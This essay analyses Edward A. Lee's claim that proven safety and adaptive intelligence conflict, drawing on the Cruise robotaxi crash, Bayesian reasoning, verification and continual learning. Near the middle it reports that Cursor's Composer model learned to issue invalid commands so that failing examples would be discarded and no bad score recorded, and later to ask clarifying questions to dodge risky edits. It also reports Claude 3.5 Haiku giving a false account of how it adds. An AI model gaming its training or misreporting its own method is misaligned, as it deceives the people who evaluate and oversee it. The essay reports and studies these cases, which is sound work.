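# Edward A. Lee's "Certainty or Intelligence: Pick One!" on the limits of guaranteeing AI behavior

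## The dilemma Lee poses, and what he means by certainty and intelligence

"Certainty or Intelligence: Pick One!" is the title of several talks by Edward A. Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley. Engineers want proof that an autonomous machine will always behave safely, and they also want it to act sensibly in situations its designers never thought of. Lee argues that they cannot have both. Today, acting sensibly in unforeseen situations usually requires a neural network, a program whose behavior comes from many numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules written by hand. If Lee is right, this is a problem for the people who certify self-driving cars and for research programs that hope to give mathematical guarantees of AI safety.

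Lee is a somewhat surprising person to make this case, because he specializes in deterministic models, in which the same starting state and inputs always produce the same behavior. He joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986, and his biography in AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* (2026) describes a career in cyber-physical systems, which join software and networks to physical machinery. In *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon* (2016), he defended deterministic models of such systems, even for safety-critical machines in uncertain surroundings. He has also written two books on technology for general readers, *Plato and the Nerd* (2017) and *The Coevolution* (2020). On AI more broadly, he told an interviewer at a 2023 conference that no measures will guarantee its ethical use and that people worry him more than machines do (Lee and Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee*).

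Lee has presented the argument in several versions. According to the programme in DATE's *Initiative on Autonomous Systems Design* (2024), he gave it as a keynote on 26 March 2024 at DATE, a European conference on electronic design, with a short extended abstract. He gave it again online for the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, on 18 April 2024. The full paper, Lee's *Certainty vs. Intelligence* (2024), appears on pages 20–32 of the proceedings of AISoLA, a conference on AI held in Crete that autumn (Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science, volume 15217). He spoke on the subject again on 18 September 2025, in an online colloquium for IPN, a Dutch computer science body.

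Lee states the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the paper, he writes that certainty and intelligence "may be fundamentally incompatible", but a few lines later he states that certainty comes only at the expense of intelligence. The abstracts for DATE (Lee, 2024, *Certainty or Intelligence*) and the Topos talk have the same hedge as the paper. On a slide from the Topos talk (Lee, 2024, *Certainty or Intelligence*), however, he calls the goals "contradictory" and jokes that he is quite certain about it. At the Dutch colloquium (Lee, 2025, *Certainty or Intelligence*), he was only "postulating" the incompatibility and asking how to get the benefits of intelligence at acceptable risk.

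Lee's dilemma involves two claims. The strong claim is that certainty and intelligence are incompatible in principle, for any intelligent system. The practical claim is that nobody can currently prove much about the large neural networks that autonomous machines need. Lee believes the practical claim too, and in the DATE abstract he describes AI technologies as resisting certainty. But a reader can accept the practical claim and still reject the strong one. Evidence about the limits of today's proof tools is mainly relevant to the practical one.

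### The robotaxi in San Francisco

Lee's example is a traffic accident. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the signal. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used reports by outside investigators Cruise had hired to reconstruct what happened next. The Nissan hit the woman at 21.7 mph and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi braked, struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again toward the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because its software detected a slipping wheel. Koopman notes that without this detection, it might have continued for 100 feet.

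Official accounts agree on the essentials. The suspension order from the state's vehicle regulator (California DMV, 2023) puts the car's second movement at about 20 feet and 7 mph. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, puts the distance at over 20 feet and says the car moved again because its detection system did not detect anyone underneath.

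Lee's statement that the taxi detected the pedestrian and braked hard needs correcting. Koopman writes that the software stopped tracking her two seconds before impact, detected her only intermittently after that, and braked because something was occupying the road ahead. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

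The case suits Lee's argument because the investigators identified no hardware or software failure, and pulling over after a collision was a safety feature. The designers had not provided for a woman thrown across from the next lane, and some Cruise staff afterwards called the idea of tracking her through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Koopman, however, points out that braking at the moment she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact altogether, and that a car which has just hit something should not move again until someone has checked. Some of what went wrong was therefore ordinary under-engineering, which makes the accident a weaker example of the unforeseeable than Lee's account implies.

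The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. In November Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In late 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to a $500,000 fine. On 10 December GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and move the engineers to its work on privately owned cars. Compton (2026) describes the latest stage of that work in *GM expands 'eyes-off' autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs*. A GM executive has said that it will eventually lead back to robotaxis, according to Popa (2026) in *GM says its self-driving cars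 will eventually double as robotaxis*.

### What a proof covers

Lee uses "certainty" in a strict sense. Being certain of a statement, such as his example that the car will stay in its lane, means giving it probability 1, or probability 0 if one is certain that it is false. A probability of 0.999999 does not qualify. Engineers who want this kind of certainty typically get it through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system cannot show a defined class of bad behavior.

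A toy case shows the steps. The engineer first writes down a model. Suppose a car travels at speed v, begins to brake t seconds after its sensors report an obstacle, and then slows at a constant rate a. The distance it covers before it stands still is

d = vt + v²/2a

The engineer then assumes that the tires grip well enough to deliver a, that the obstacle stays put, and that the sensors report it while it is still farther away than d. Next, the engineer defines the bad behavior as touching the obstacle. The one-line proof is that the car stops within d and the obstacle lies beyond d, so the car never touches it. Real verification deals with programs and circuits that have astronomically many possible states, and computers do the reasoning, but the result has the same form. If the assumptions hold and the logic is sound, the model cannot do the bad thing.

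Only what comes after that "if" is beyond doubt. Koopman's figures put the woman 21.5 feet ahead of the taxi when she entered its lane, with the taxi moving at 18.4 mph. If the car can brake at 8 meters per second squared and we treat her as stationary, it needs about 14 feet to stop once the brakes take hold, which leaves a little over a quarter of a second for the software to react. That arithmetic is certain, but no theorem about the model can settle whether the road in San Francisco was dry, whether the sensors would register a falling body as an obstacle, or whether she would stay where she landed.

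A proof also doesn't rule out bad behavior that nobody defined. The toy proof covers only whether the car hits an obstacle, not what it does afterwards. Similarly, if Cruise had proved that its software always pulls over after registering a lateral collision of that kind, the proof would have been correct and the car would still have dragged the woman.

People in the field know this difficulty well. David Dill of Stanford, who has worked on formal verification since 1983, calls the need to define "correctness" one huge problem in his abstract for AISoLA 2026. The other is the amount of computation that proofs require. He thinks AI coding agents may now overcome both problems, because they can apply the full range of verification methods much faster than people can. That would make proofs easier to produce and more common, which would weaken any version of the practical claim that rests on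 the labor involved, but it would not by itself make the assumptions true.

### Two kinds of model

Whether a proof about a model is useful depends on how the model relates to the thing it describes, and Lee distinguishes two kinds of model. A scientific model, such as a model of city traffic, describes something that already exists, so scientists judge the model by how well it fits and correct it when it doesn't. Engineers write an engineering model, such as a chip design, before the thing is built, and they reject a chip that doesn't fit the model.

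The statistician George Box said that all models are wrong but some are useful, and Lee takes him to have meant scientific models. Lee proposes a matching slogan for engineering models, "all physical systems are wrong, but some are useful". A program is usually an engineering model. It specifies what the electronics should do, and manufacturers have become so good at building electronics that match the specification that a modest processor can carry out billions of operations a second for years without a mistake. Proofs about software are therefore worth having, because a property proved of the program will almost always hold for the machine running it.

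No manufacturer guarantees that a city street will match a specification. Traffic law is the closest thing to one, and the Cruise accident shows how loosely the street conforms to it. The woman crossed against the signal, and the Nissan's driver hit her and fled. The taxi itself had accelerated while she was in the crosswalk in front of it, which Koopman considers a possible breach of California's rules. Engineers can make some environments fit a specification more closely by fencing off a track or clearing people out of a factory cell, and Lee allows for this when he writes that we usually cannot design the environment, "at least not completely". But a model of a public road has to be a scientific one, always approximate and always missing something. Lee's earlier keynote, *A Fundamental Look at Models and Intelligence*, had already called every modeling framework an imperfect mirror of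 reality.

Lee's dilemma follows from this. If the model of the street will always be incomplete, the machine has to learn what the model leaves out. But a machine that learns changes after it leaves the factory, so whatever engineers proved about it beforehand may no longer apply.

### Intelligence as adaptability

For a definition of intelligence Lee starts from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who take it to be an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

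Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over environments μ, V(π, μ) is how well the agent can expect to do in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces that environment. The score is a weighted total of success in which simple environments count for most. (Lee's paraphrase makes the weight grow with complexity, which is backwards, though nothing in his argument hangs on it.)

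The formula works only if every environment is computable, meaning that some program could in principle reproduce it. Lee rejects that assumption. He has argued in earlier work that no experiment could test whether the physical world is computable, and here he goes further, following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who holds that some true facts about the world may be impossible to state formally. If a street were a computable function, somebody could in principle write the function down and try to prove things about it, and the remaining obstacles would be finding the right function and coping with its size. Denying computability therefore already takes Lee partway to the strong claim, and a reader who thinks that physics is computable has a reason to reject this step.

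Lee keeps the range of environments from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. An agent that does well in many environments must be adaptable, and Lee considers adaptability the essential part of intelligence. He describes it as a form of learning, an ability to improve from observations, and he also expects an intelligent system to behave reasonably in circumstances it has not met before. Lee accepts that, under this definition, a being that already knew everything would not count as intelligent because it would have nothing to learn. He sets this case aside by citing David Wolpert's proof that no mechanism inside the physical world can predict that world perfectly.

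Lee joins two abilities under adaptability, but a system can have one without the other. A car with a fixed rule to stay put after any collision would have acted reasonably that night in San Francisco without learning anything. Lee also counts Cruise's recall as a form of learning, with the advantage that one car's experience improved the whole fleet. But Cruise's engineers did the learning. They spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and running simulations, then rewrote one component. Engineers who work that way can check each new version before they release it. Lee's definition also covers a car that rewrites itself while driving, which is much harder to vouch for.

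Lee builds two arguments on these definitions. The first is that a system that is certain cannot learn, because by Bayes' law no observation can change a probability of 1 or 0. The second is that logic and mathematics, which any proof needs, grew out of an intelligence rooted in prediction, so the certainty they provide cannot be about intelligent systems.

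## The first argument: a system that is certain cannot learn

Bayes' law is the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write S for a statement, such as "the car will stay in its lane", and O for an observation. The law is

p(S|O) = p(O|S) · p(S) / p(O)

Here p(S) is the prior, the probability of S before the observation, and p(S|O) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The term p(O|S) is how probable the observation is if S is true, and p(O) is how probable it is overall. Lee is a Bayesian, so he treats probability as a measure of somebody's uncertainty rather than of randomness in the world.

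He derives two cases. If S is certainly false, then p(S) = 0 and the top of the fraction is zero. The bottom is not zero, because the observation has in fact occurred, so the posterior is 0. If S is certainly true, we need the overall probability of the observation:

p(O) = p(O|S) · p(S) + p(O|not S) · p(not S)

With p(S) = 1 and p(not S) = 0, the right-hand side reduces to p(O|S). The fraction in Bayes' law is then p(O|S) divided by itself, so the posterior is 1. In both cases the posterior equals the prior, whatever the observation. Lee titled his slide on this result "Certainty Means You Can't Learn".

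### A person under the car

Lee illustrates the result with a car that has just hit a pedestrian, as in the Cruise accident, and must estimate the probability that the person is underneath it. He gives no numbers, but the effect is easier to see with invented ones.

Suppose the prior is one in a million, or odds of 1 to 999,999. The car then detects an unusual drag on one wheel, which is 1,000 times more likely if someone is there than if nobody is. Bayes' law multiplies the odds by 1,000, and the probability rises to about 0.1%. A second, independent signal of the same strength multiplies the odds by 1,000 again and raises the probability to about 50%, which is high enough that the car should stay where it is.

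Now suppose that an engineer has proved that no pedestrian would fit under the car (Lee's own example) and has therefore set the prior to 0. Multiplying 0 by 1,000 twice, or even a million times, still gives 0.

The same sum is simpler on a logarithmic scale. One in a million is about −6, each signal adds 3, and even odds are 0. A probability of 0 is minus infinity, where adding 3 makes no difference. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the converse point that someone who starts between 0 and 1 cannot reach either through a finite number of observations, each of finite strength. No amount of test driving could therefore make an engineer certain, in Lee's sense, that a car is safe, so that certainty has to come from a proof or from a decision to stop doubting.

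Statisticians have long known that certainty prevents learning. Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley recommended keeping a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise you would remain unconvinced even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* makes an exception for whatever logic can show to be true or false, which can be given a probability of 1 or 0. This exception covers mathematical proofs.

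The argument from Bayes' law is only part of Lee's case. He calls it "rather trivial" in the paper, and in his talk he asked whether Bayes' law was the real reason for the conflict before moving on to other reasons. But it is the only part that has the form of a derivation, so if any part could establish the strong claim outright, it would be this one.

### Whose certainty?

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

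1. Engineers who want certainty want the statement "this system is safe" to have probability 1.
2. No observation can change a probability of 1.
3. A system whose probabilities no observation can change cannot learn.
4. A system that cannot learn is not intelligent.
5. So a system that is certain to be safe is not intelligent.

The step about observations applies Bayes' law, and the step from learning to intelligence follows from Lee's definition of intelligence. The problem is that Lee starts with the engineers' probabilities and then switches to the machine's without saying so.

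Lee's two examples differ in the same way. On the slides, the statement is that the car will stay in its lane and the observation is the path it took, so the learner is a person watching the car. In the paper, the statement is about a pedestrian and the evidence comes from the car's sensors, so the learner is more naturally the car. An engineer can be certain how the car will behave even when the car's estimates about the road are uncertain. Suppose a program only applies Bayes' law to a prior of one in a million. A programmer can prove that its estimate will be about 50% after two signals like those above and that, rounding aside, no number of them will raise it to exactly 1, which would mean certainty.

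### Certain of what?

The argument also wrongly infers that a system that is certain of one statement cannot learn anything. A car that can never exceed 30 mph can still learn where the potholes are. Hedge, an algorithm devised by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, is a precise example of learning under a proven guarantee.

Hedge chooses among N "experts", which might be weather forecasters or rival programs for driving a car. Each expert has a weight, which starts at 1/N. In each round, the algorithm picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then receives a loss between 0 and 1 for every expert, which measures how badly that expert did, and multiplies the expert's weight by e^(−η · loss), where η is a fixed learning rate. Experts with higher losses therefore become less likely to be picked.

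The guarantee concerns regret, which is the algorithm's expected total loss minus the total loss of the single expert that turns out to have been best. With η = √(8 ln N / T), the regret after T rounds is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) reports. For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107, or roughly a hundredth of a unit per round.

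The proof is short. Let W be the sum of the weights, L the algorithm's expected total loss and L* the best expert's total loss. The best expert's weight is part of the sum, so after T rounds W is at least e^(−ηL*)/N. A standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma gives a limit from the other side: W is at most e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two together gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

and the learning rate above makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

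*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that the bound holds for every sequence of losses, assuming only that the losses are bounded. Where the losses come from doesn't matter. The bound would hold even on a street that no computer program could reproduce, so Lee's doubts about computability don't affect it. Hedge also follows Cromwell's rule internally. An expert that starts with weight 0 keeps it forever, so the algorithm has to start every expert above zero. The theorem about Hedge has probability 1 and the algorithm still learns, because the theorem is about the bound, while learning changes the experts' weights.

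Lee has a good answer to this, because regret is measured only against the available experts. If a loss of 1 stands for a collision, the theorem allows about 107 more collisions than the best expert would have had. And if all ten experts would pull over with a woman under the car, Hedge will too. Hedge refutes the general claim that a system with a proven guarantee cannot learn, but people who certify cars want to know that a particular bad thing won't happen, which a regret bound doesn't guarantee.

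A recent experiment with language models has the same strength and weakness. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) started with models that their developers had compressed by rounding each trained number to one of a few allowed values. All the numbers in a given interval round to the same value, and the method's update formula mathematically guarantees that each number stays within its interval, however long the later training continues. The updated models learned 83–99% of a set of new facts, and rounding their numbers again reproduced the released values.

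But staying within the intervals guarantees little about the model's behavior. When the team forced one failed update back inside them, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million. A working model scores in the tens. So Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the released model remain valid for the updated one. Their proof also depends on how precisely the computer stores the numbers, a condition they discovered during the work. In each of two long runs, one number out of 1.4 billion ended up outside its interval.

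### Proofs with an "if"

A proof about a physical system always has conditions of this kind. Let A stand for all the assumptions behind a safety proof and S for the statement that the car is safe. The proof establishes that p(S|A) = 1. The probability that matters on the road is

p(S) = p(A) + p(S|not A) · (1 − p(A))

and this is below 1 whenever the assumptions might be false and the car might be unsafe without them.

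Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that the tires will grip as the proof assumes, and thinks the car has an even chance of being safe if they don't. Then p(S) is 99.5%. The test cars start to skid in a way that is 50 times more likely if the assumption is false. Bayes' law lowers the engineer's confidence in the assumption from 99% to about 66%, and p(S) falls to about 83%. The engineer has learned something important, even though the proof is still valid. If a car hit something, the engineer could immediately conclude that an assumption had failed, because the proof rules out a collision when all its assumptions hold.

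This is more consistent than Lee's Bayes argument with his own view that verification proves things about models. On that view, a proof that no pedestrian fits under the car is about a modeled car and a modeled pedestrian. It justifies a very low prior for a real person being under a real car, but not a prior of 0, so an engineer who chooses 0 has made a mistake.

Lee's best reply would be that engineers can question an assumption later, but the machine they built on it often has no way to revise it. If its software can't represent a person under the car, or gives that possibility probability 0, it can't treat any signal from the wheels as evidence of one. Designers can add a monitor that checks whether the tires are gripping, but the monitor also has assumptions, such as a working wheel sensor, and at some point the checking has to stop. This reply seems right, and it is a good reason to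 distrust any proof whose assumptions nobody monitors.

It doesn't establish a trade-off between certainty and intelligence, though. A proof about a car that never learns is also conditional, since its tires can lose their grip too. Giving up intelligence therefore doesn't make an engineer certain about what will happen on the street. A simpler car does require fewer assumptions and an easier proof, which supports Lee's practical claim but not the strong one.

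### Three ways to adapt

The force of Lee's argument depends on when and how a network adapts. Most adaptation happens in training, before release. Developers adjust the network's numbers, called weights, then freeze them and test the result. Any proof about the finished network comes after the learning has ended, so the Bayes argument does not apply to it. This does not settle whether anyone can prove much about such a large network.

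A frozen network can also adapt by using new information in its input. A chatbot that remembers your name looks it up in stored text, and its weights stay the same. The essay *When Memories Get Good* predicted that such written memories would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents built on Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 received feedback after each task. Some of it was weak, like a customer confirming that a problem was solved, and some gave the correct sequence of actions after a failure. By Lee's definition, an agent that improves this way is learning. But its network still turns inputs into outputs by the same fixed calculation, so a theorem covering every possible input would also cover inputs that contain memories. Nobody has such a theorem for a large language model, but that is a practical obstacle unrelated to priors.

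Lee's worry is strongest when a network's weights change after release. A proof about the old network does not carry over to the new one unless it also covers the rule for changing the weights, as the proof about Hedge does. Even when the weights change, the problem is that the engineers' proof is about a network that is no longer running, not that somebody held a prior of 1.

### Learning after release, from Tay to 2026

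Lee's cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users got it to post racist messages in less than a day. Lee thinks OpenAI was wise not to let ChatGPT learn from users while serving them, because such learning would make its behavior impossible to control or predict. He also suggests that the lack of this learning interaction may be all that separates ChatGPT from true intelligence. In 2024 he expected researchers to find ways to reduce the risks and then restore the interaction.

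That has happened only in part. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers in January 2026 still froze their leading models before release and updated them in separate steps, and continual learning at scale had not arrived. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that researchers first saw this in tiny models more than 35 years ago and that it remains just as inevitable in large ones. The Oxford article adds that a model that can forget its skills can also forget its safety training, because both are in the same weights.

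Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), considers forgetting "totally curable". He has founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. His reason is close to Lee's. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating.

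Some companies have shortened the interval between updates to a few hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor had earlier reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its code-completion model and collect data for the next training step. Each version of Composer is frozen while people use it, and Cursor runs a set of tests before each release.

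The training has gone wrong in ways its designers did not foresee. At one stage, the company discarded any example containing an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Jackson and colleagues found the second problem through monitoring and corrected both by changing the training. So learning from users has returned in a supervised form, with tests and monitoring rather than proofs as the safeguards.

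Providers update models without renaming them, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, so a model that passed its safety tests at release may be different a month later without outsiders knowing. Regulators have started to accept changes that a developer declares in advance. The EU's AI Act exempts such changes from a new assessment if the original one covered them, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices file a plan for future modifications.

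Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested whether updates to language models stay within a declared scope. They fixed the scope before training, then counted the decisions that changed outside it. For narrow updates, such as medical training, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside its scope, but accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, so an average score would not have revealed the disruption.

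Updates did much better when Usama and Qadir also trained the model to repeat its old decisions on a range of other prompts. They could then certify, from a few hundred to a few thousand samples, that no more than 5% of decisions outside the scope had changed. These certificates have a stated chance of being wrong, so they don't provide certainty in Lee's sense, and they cover only outputs that resemble decisions, such as multiple-choice answers. Usama and Qadir could not certify any update in open-ended conversation. Even without an update, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of a model's responses.

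## The second argument: logic comes from intelligence, and proof cannot reach it

Lee puts more weight on his second argument, which he calls radical and expects many readers to reject. It concerns the origin of logic and mathematics and has six steps.

1. Certainty comes from procedures that follow fixed rules and come to an end, such as algorithms and proofs.
2. People can follow such a procedure only if it is short and involves little data.
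3. An explanation is a procedure of this kind that people can follow and whose rules they accept.
4. A neural network reaches its answers through billions or trillions of arithmetic operations, so a list of those operations explains nothing.
5. Intelligence rests on prediction, in networks as in animals, and logic and mathematics grew out of it.
6. So the certainty that logic and mathematics provide cannot be about intelligent systems.

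The step about short procedures draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1970s that people cannot make the fully rational decisions economists assumed, because they can handle only a limited number of reasoning steps and limited data. He called this bounded rationality. Chess players, for example, see the whole board but are still uncertain how a move will turn out because they can't work through all the continuations. Lee (2022), in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, adds that people struggle with a few dozen steps, while computers can easily carry out billions.

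On his slides, Lee defines an explanation as "a short algorithm where the well-defined rules are socially agreed upon". By this definition, a bank explains a refused loan if it tells the applicant that her debts exceed her income, but not if it hands her a printout of the trillion calculations its neural network made, even if every line is correct.

In a 2022 talk, Lee had already concluded that explainable AI is "unachievable in any useful form". One of his examples suggests that this conclusion goes too far. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues built a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer. They trained a network on deliberately misleading pictures, and the tool showed that the network was telling wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Lee calls such explanations crude, but he accepts that they help find faults in training data.

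### Prediction in GPT-4 and in a worm

Lee's evidence about prediction comes partly from experiments on GPT-4 that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2023. GPT-4 works by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It gave the wrong answer when the team asked it to simplify a complicated algebraic expression, but got it right when they asked it to break the task into steps.

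In another problem, a rabbit population grows by a factor of a each year, and then people adopt b of the rabbits. After three years, x rabbits have become 27x − 26. Applying the yearly rule three times gives a³x − b(a² + a + 1), so a is 3 and b is 2. Lee shows one answer that is wrong "in a surprisingly plausible way" and one that is correct. GPT-4 could also restate the problem as a function f(x) = ax − b applied three times.

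Lee gives the models' mistakes as much weight as their successes. The processors that run these models do arithmetic almost flawlessly, so a model that used them directly for its sums would not make such mistakes. GPT-4's mistakes looked to him like a graduate student's, and GPT-3's like a 15-year-old's. He concludes that the models' mathematical ability emerged from prediction. Models have since become far better at mathematics and often run a program to calculate, but these improvements don't refute his claim about where the ability came from.

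His other evidence is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 96 muscles and 302 neurons, with about 8,000 connections between the neurons. When its neurons command a movement, they also send a signal back to the sensory neurons, which lets the worm distinguish the effects of its own movement from outside events. In this sense, its nervous system predicts what its movements will feel like. Lee also cites Mathias Lechner and colleagues, who could do certain tasks with much smaller artificial networks by modeling them on the worm's wiring.

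This is suggestive, but the worm and GPT-4 have little in common beyond the word "prediction". The worm's wiring predicts the results of its own movements, while GPT-4 learned patterns in text. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction*, also base intelligent behavior on prediction, but use it to distinguish biological intelligence from what AI systems do. They argue that living things tailor their predictions to particular surroundings, while AI models often lose detail by generalizing.

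### From origins to limits

According to his keynote abstract in AISoLA's 2024 programme, Lee holds that people invented logic and mathematics "because of their predictive value" rather than discovering them. Even if he is right, his conclusion doesn't follow, because how an ability arose doesn't settle whether anyone can prove a limit on what it will do.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes Vibecheck, a verifier, or program that proves things about neural networks. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It came second of 13 tools and incurred no penalties for wrong answers. If Lee is right about language models, Vibecheck is a product of prediction, but the validity of its proofs depends only on the proofs themselves.

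There is also a direct reason to think that proof can reach a neural network. A frozen network always performs the same calculation, and a digital camera can send it only a finite number of different pictures, so a computer with unlimited time could check them all. Nobody will ever do this, because if a picture is made up of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits. But the obstacle is only scale, so the strong claim is false for statements about what a frozen network will output.

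Lee nearly concedes this when he writes that computers' rationality is much less bounded than ours, and that certainty becomes possible if people trust the methods the computers use. Bounded rationality then explains why we can't follow the reasoning ourselves, but not why we can't have the proof.

### Causes, interaction and the bicycle

A proof about a network's outputs doesn't cover the world outside the computer, and Lee has further doubts about that world, one of which concerns causes. He cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that observation alone can't establish that A causes B without prior assumptions about causes or an intervention. Lee has also shown that sets of deterministic models can be incomplete. He constructs a series of models of colliding objects, each with exactly one outcome, and the series converges on a case that no deterministic model in the set covers.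 He says this result is about models, not reality, but he takes it as a reason to allow for events without causes, and he thinks certainty requires causes.

Formal verification can handle more than one possible outcome, though. Engineers can write a model that allows several outcomes and prove that the bad one isn't among them. If a collision might send a ball left or right, a proof that covers both directions is valid whether or not anything causes the ball to go left.

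Lee's other doubt concerns interaction. He uses "computation" for a procedure that receives all its inputs at the start, works on discrete data in discrete steps, and stops with an answer. A robot receives inputs while it operates, and its actions change them. Lee concludes that interactive machines can do things no computation can.

Part of this follows from Lee's definition, and it does not rule out proving properties of interactive machines. *Tradeoffs in Reactive Systems Design* (Castrillón-Mazo, Jerad and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a seminar Lee co-organized, where Marjan Sirjani of Mälardalen University described an industrial algorithm that is supposed to keep only one of several redundant controllers in charge. Formal verification showed that two could take charge at the same time, and her team worked out a remedy.

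Lee points out that some physical systems, such as the weather, are chaotic, so tiny errors in a simulation grow until the simulation is useless. But a proof of stability doesn't have to predict a path. Suppose engineers find a quantity V, rather like energy, that is zero when a drone hovers where it should and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from any state where it is below some limit c, then a drone that starts with V below c will stay below c, whatever path it takes. At AISoLA 2024, where Lee gave his keynote, Thomas Henzinger advocated training neural networks to provide such quantities for controllers that are themselves neural networks, and then verifying both, according to the conference programme. One of his collaborators was Lechner, whose worm-inspired networks Lee cites.

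Lee has since extended his ideas about interaction in *Will Embodied AI Become Sentient* (2025), which argues that robots that act in order to sense can reason about causes, so it may become reasonable to hold them accountable. They may also become sentient, he argues, but we could never know for sure. In his 2026 keynote, according to AISoLA, he argued that the real world contains information that nobody can represent digitally and that observation captures only a small part of what is there, so even a robot may have to get on a bicycle to learn to ride one.

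If this is right, it limits what engineers can know about a street, but not what they can prove about a digital controller. The controller also receives only digital readings, so a proof that covers every possible reading covers every input it could respond to. The proof can't cover how the street will respond to the controller, because engineers have only an incomplete scientific model of the street.

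### How a Claude model adds

Lee predicts that people will remain unable to explain the behavior of AI systems as a step-by-step procedure. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested something close to this by tracing how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

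The researchers' account is an explanation in Lee's sense, since it is short and anyone can follow it. So a vast number of operations can sometimes have a short and accurate description. But the researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. The explanation also doesn't prove that the model adds every pair of numbers correctly. By contrast, for some of the small networks described below, engineers have proofs about what the networks do but no short account of how they do it.

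### The right to an explanation

The model's false account of its own method supports Lee's case against enforcing the legal right to an explanation in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and in Article 86 of its AI Act. With Moez Ben Haj Hmida, a visiting scholar, he gave ChatGPT legal cases and asked it to explain various possible decisions. For most of the cases, it could convincingly justify any of the decisions. Lee expects that enforcement would lead developers to train models specifically to produce such justifications, which would make decisions even harder to contest. He doesn't report the number of cases or a scoring method, so the test is anecdotal, but his worry is reasonable.

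However, Article 86 requires less than Lee's argument implies. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system in one of several listed fields, such as credit or hiring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a bank loan could qualify, but someone hit by a robotaxi could not, because the article doesn't cover driving. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026.

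The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR in a similar way in February 2025, in a case about automated credit scoring by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that providing a complex formula is not enough, and that a company must describe in understandable terms the procedure and principles it actually applied. The court therefore agrees with Lee that a list of operations is not an explanation, but it still requires one. Lee's objection then becomes a question of how to check that the explanation is true. For a loan, one test is to rerun the application with a higher income and see whether the decision changes.

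### What verifiers can prove

Lee wrote in 2024 that formal methods can handle only very small neural networks, and that expecting the gap to close seems "delusional". Whether he is right depends on what one wants to prove.

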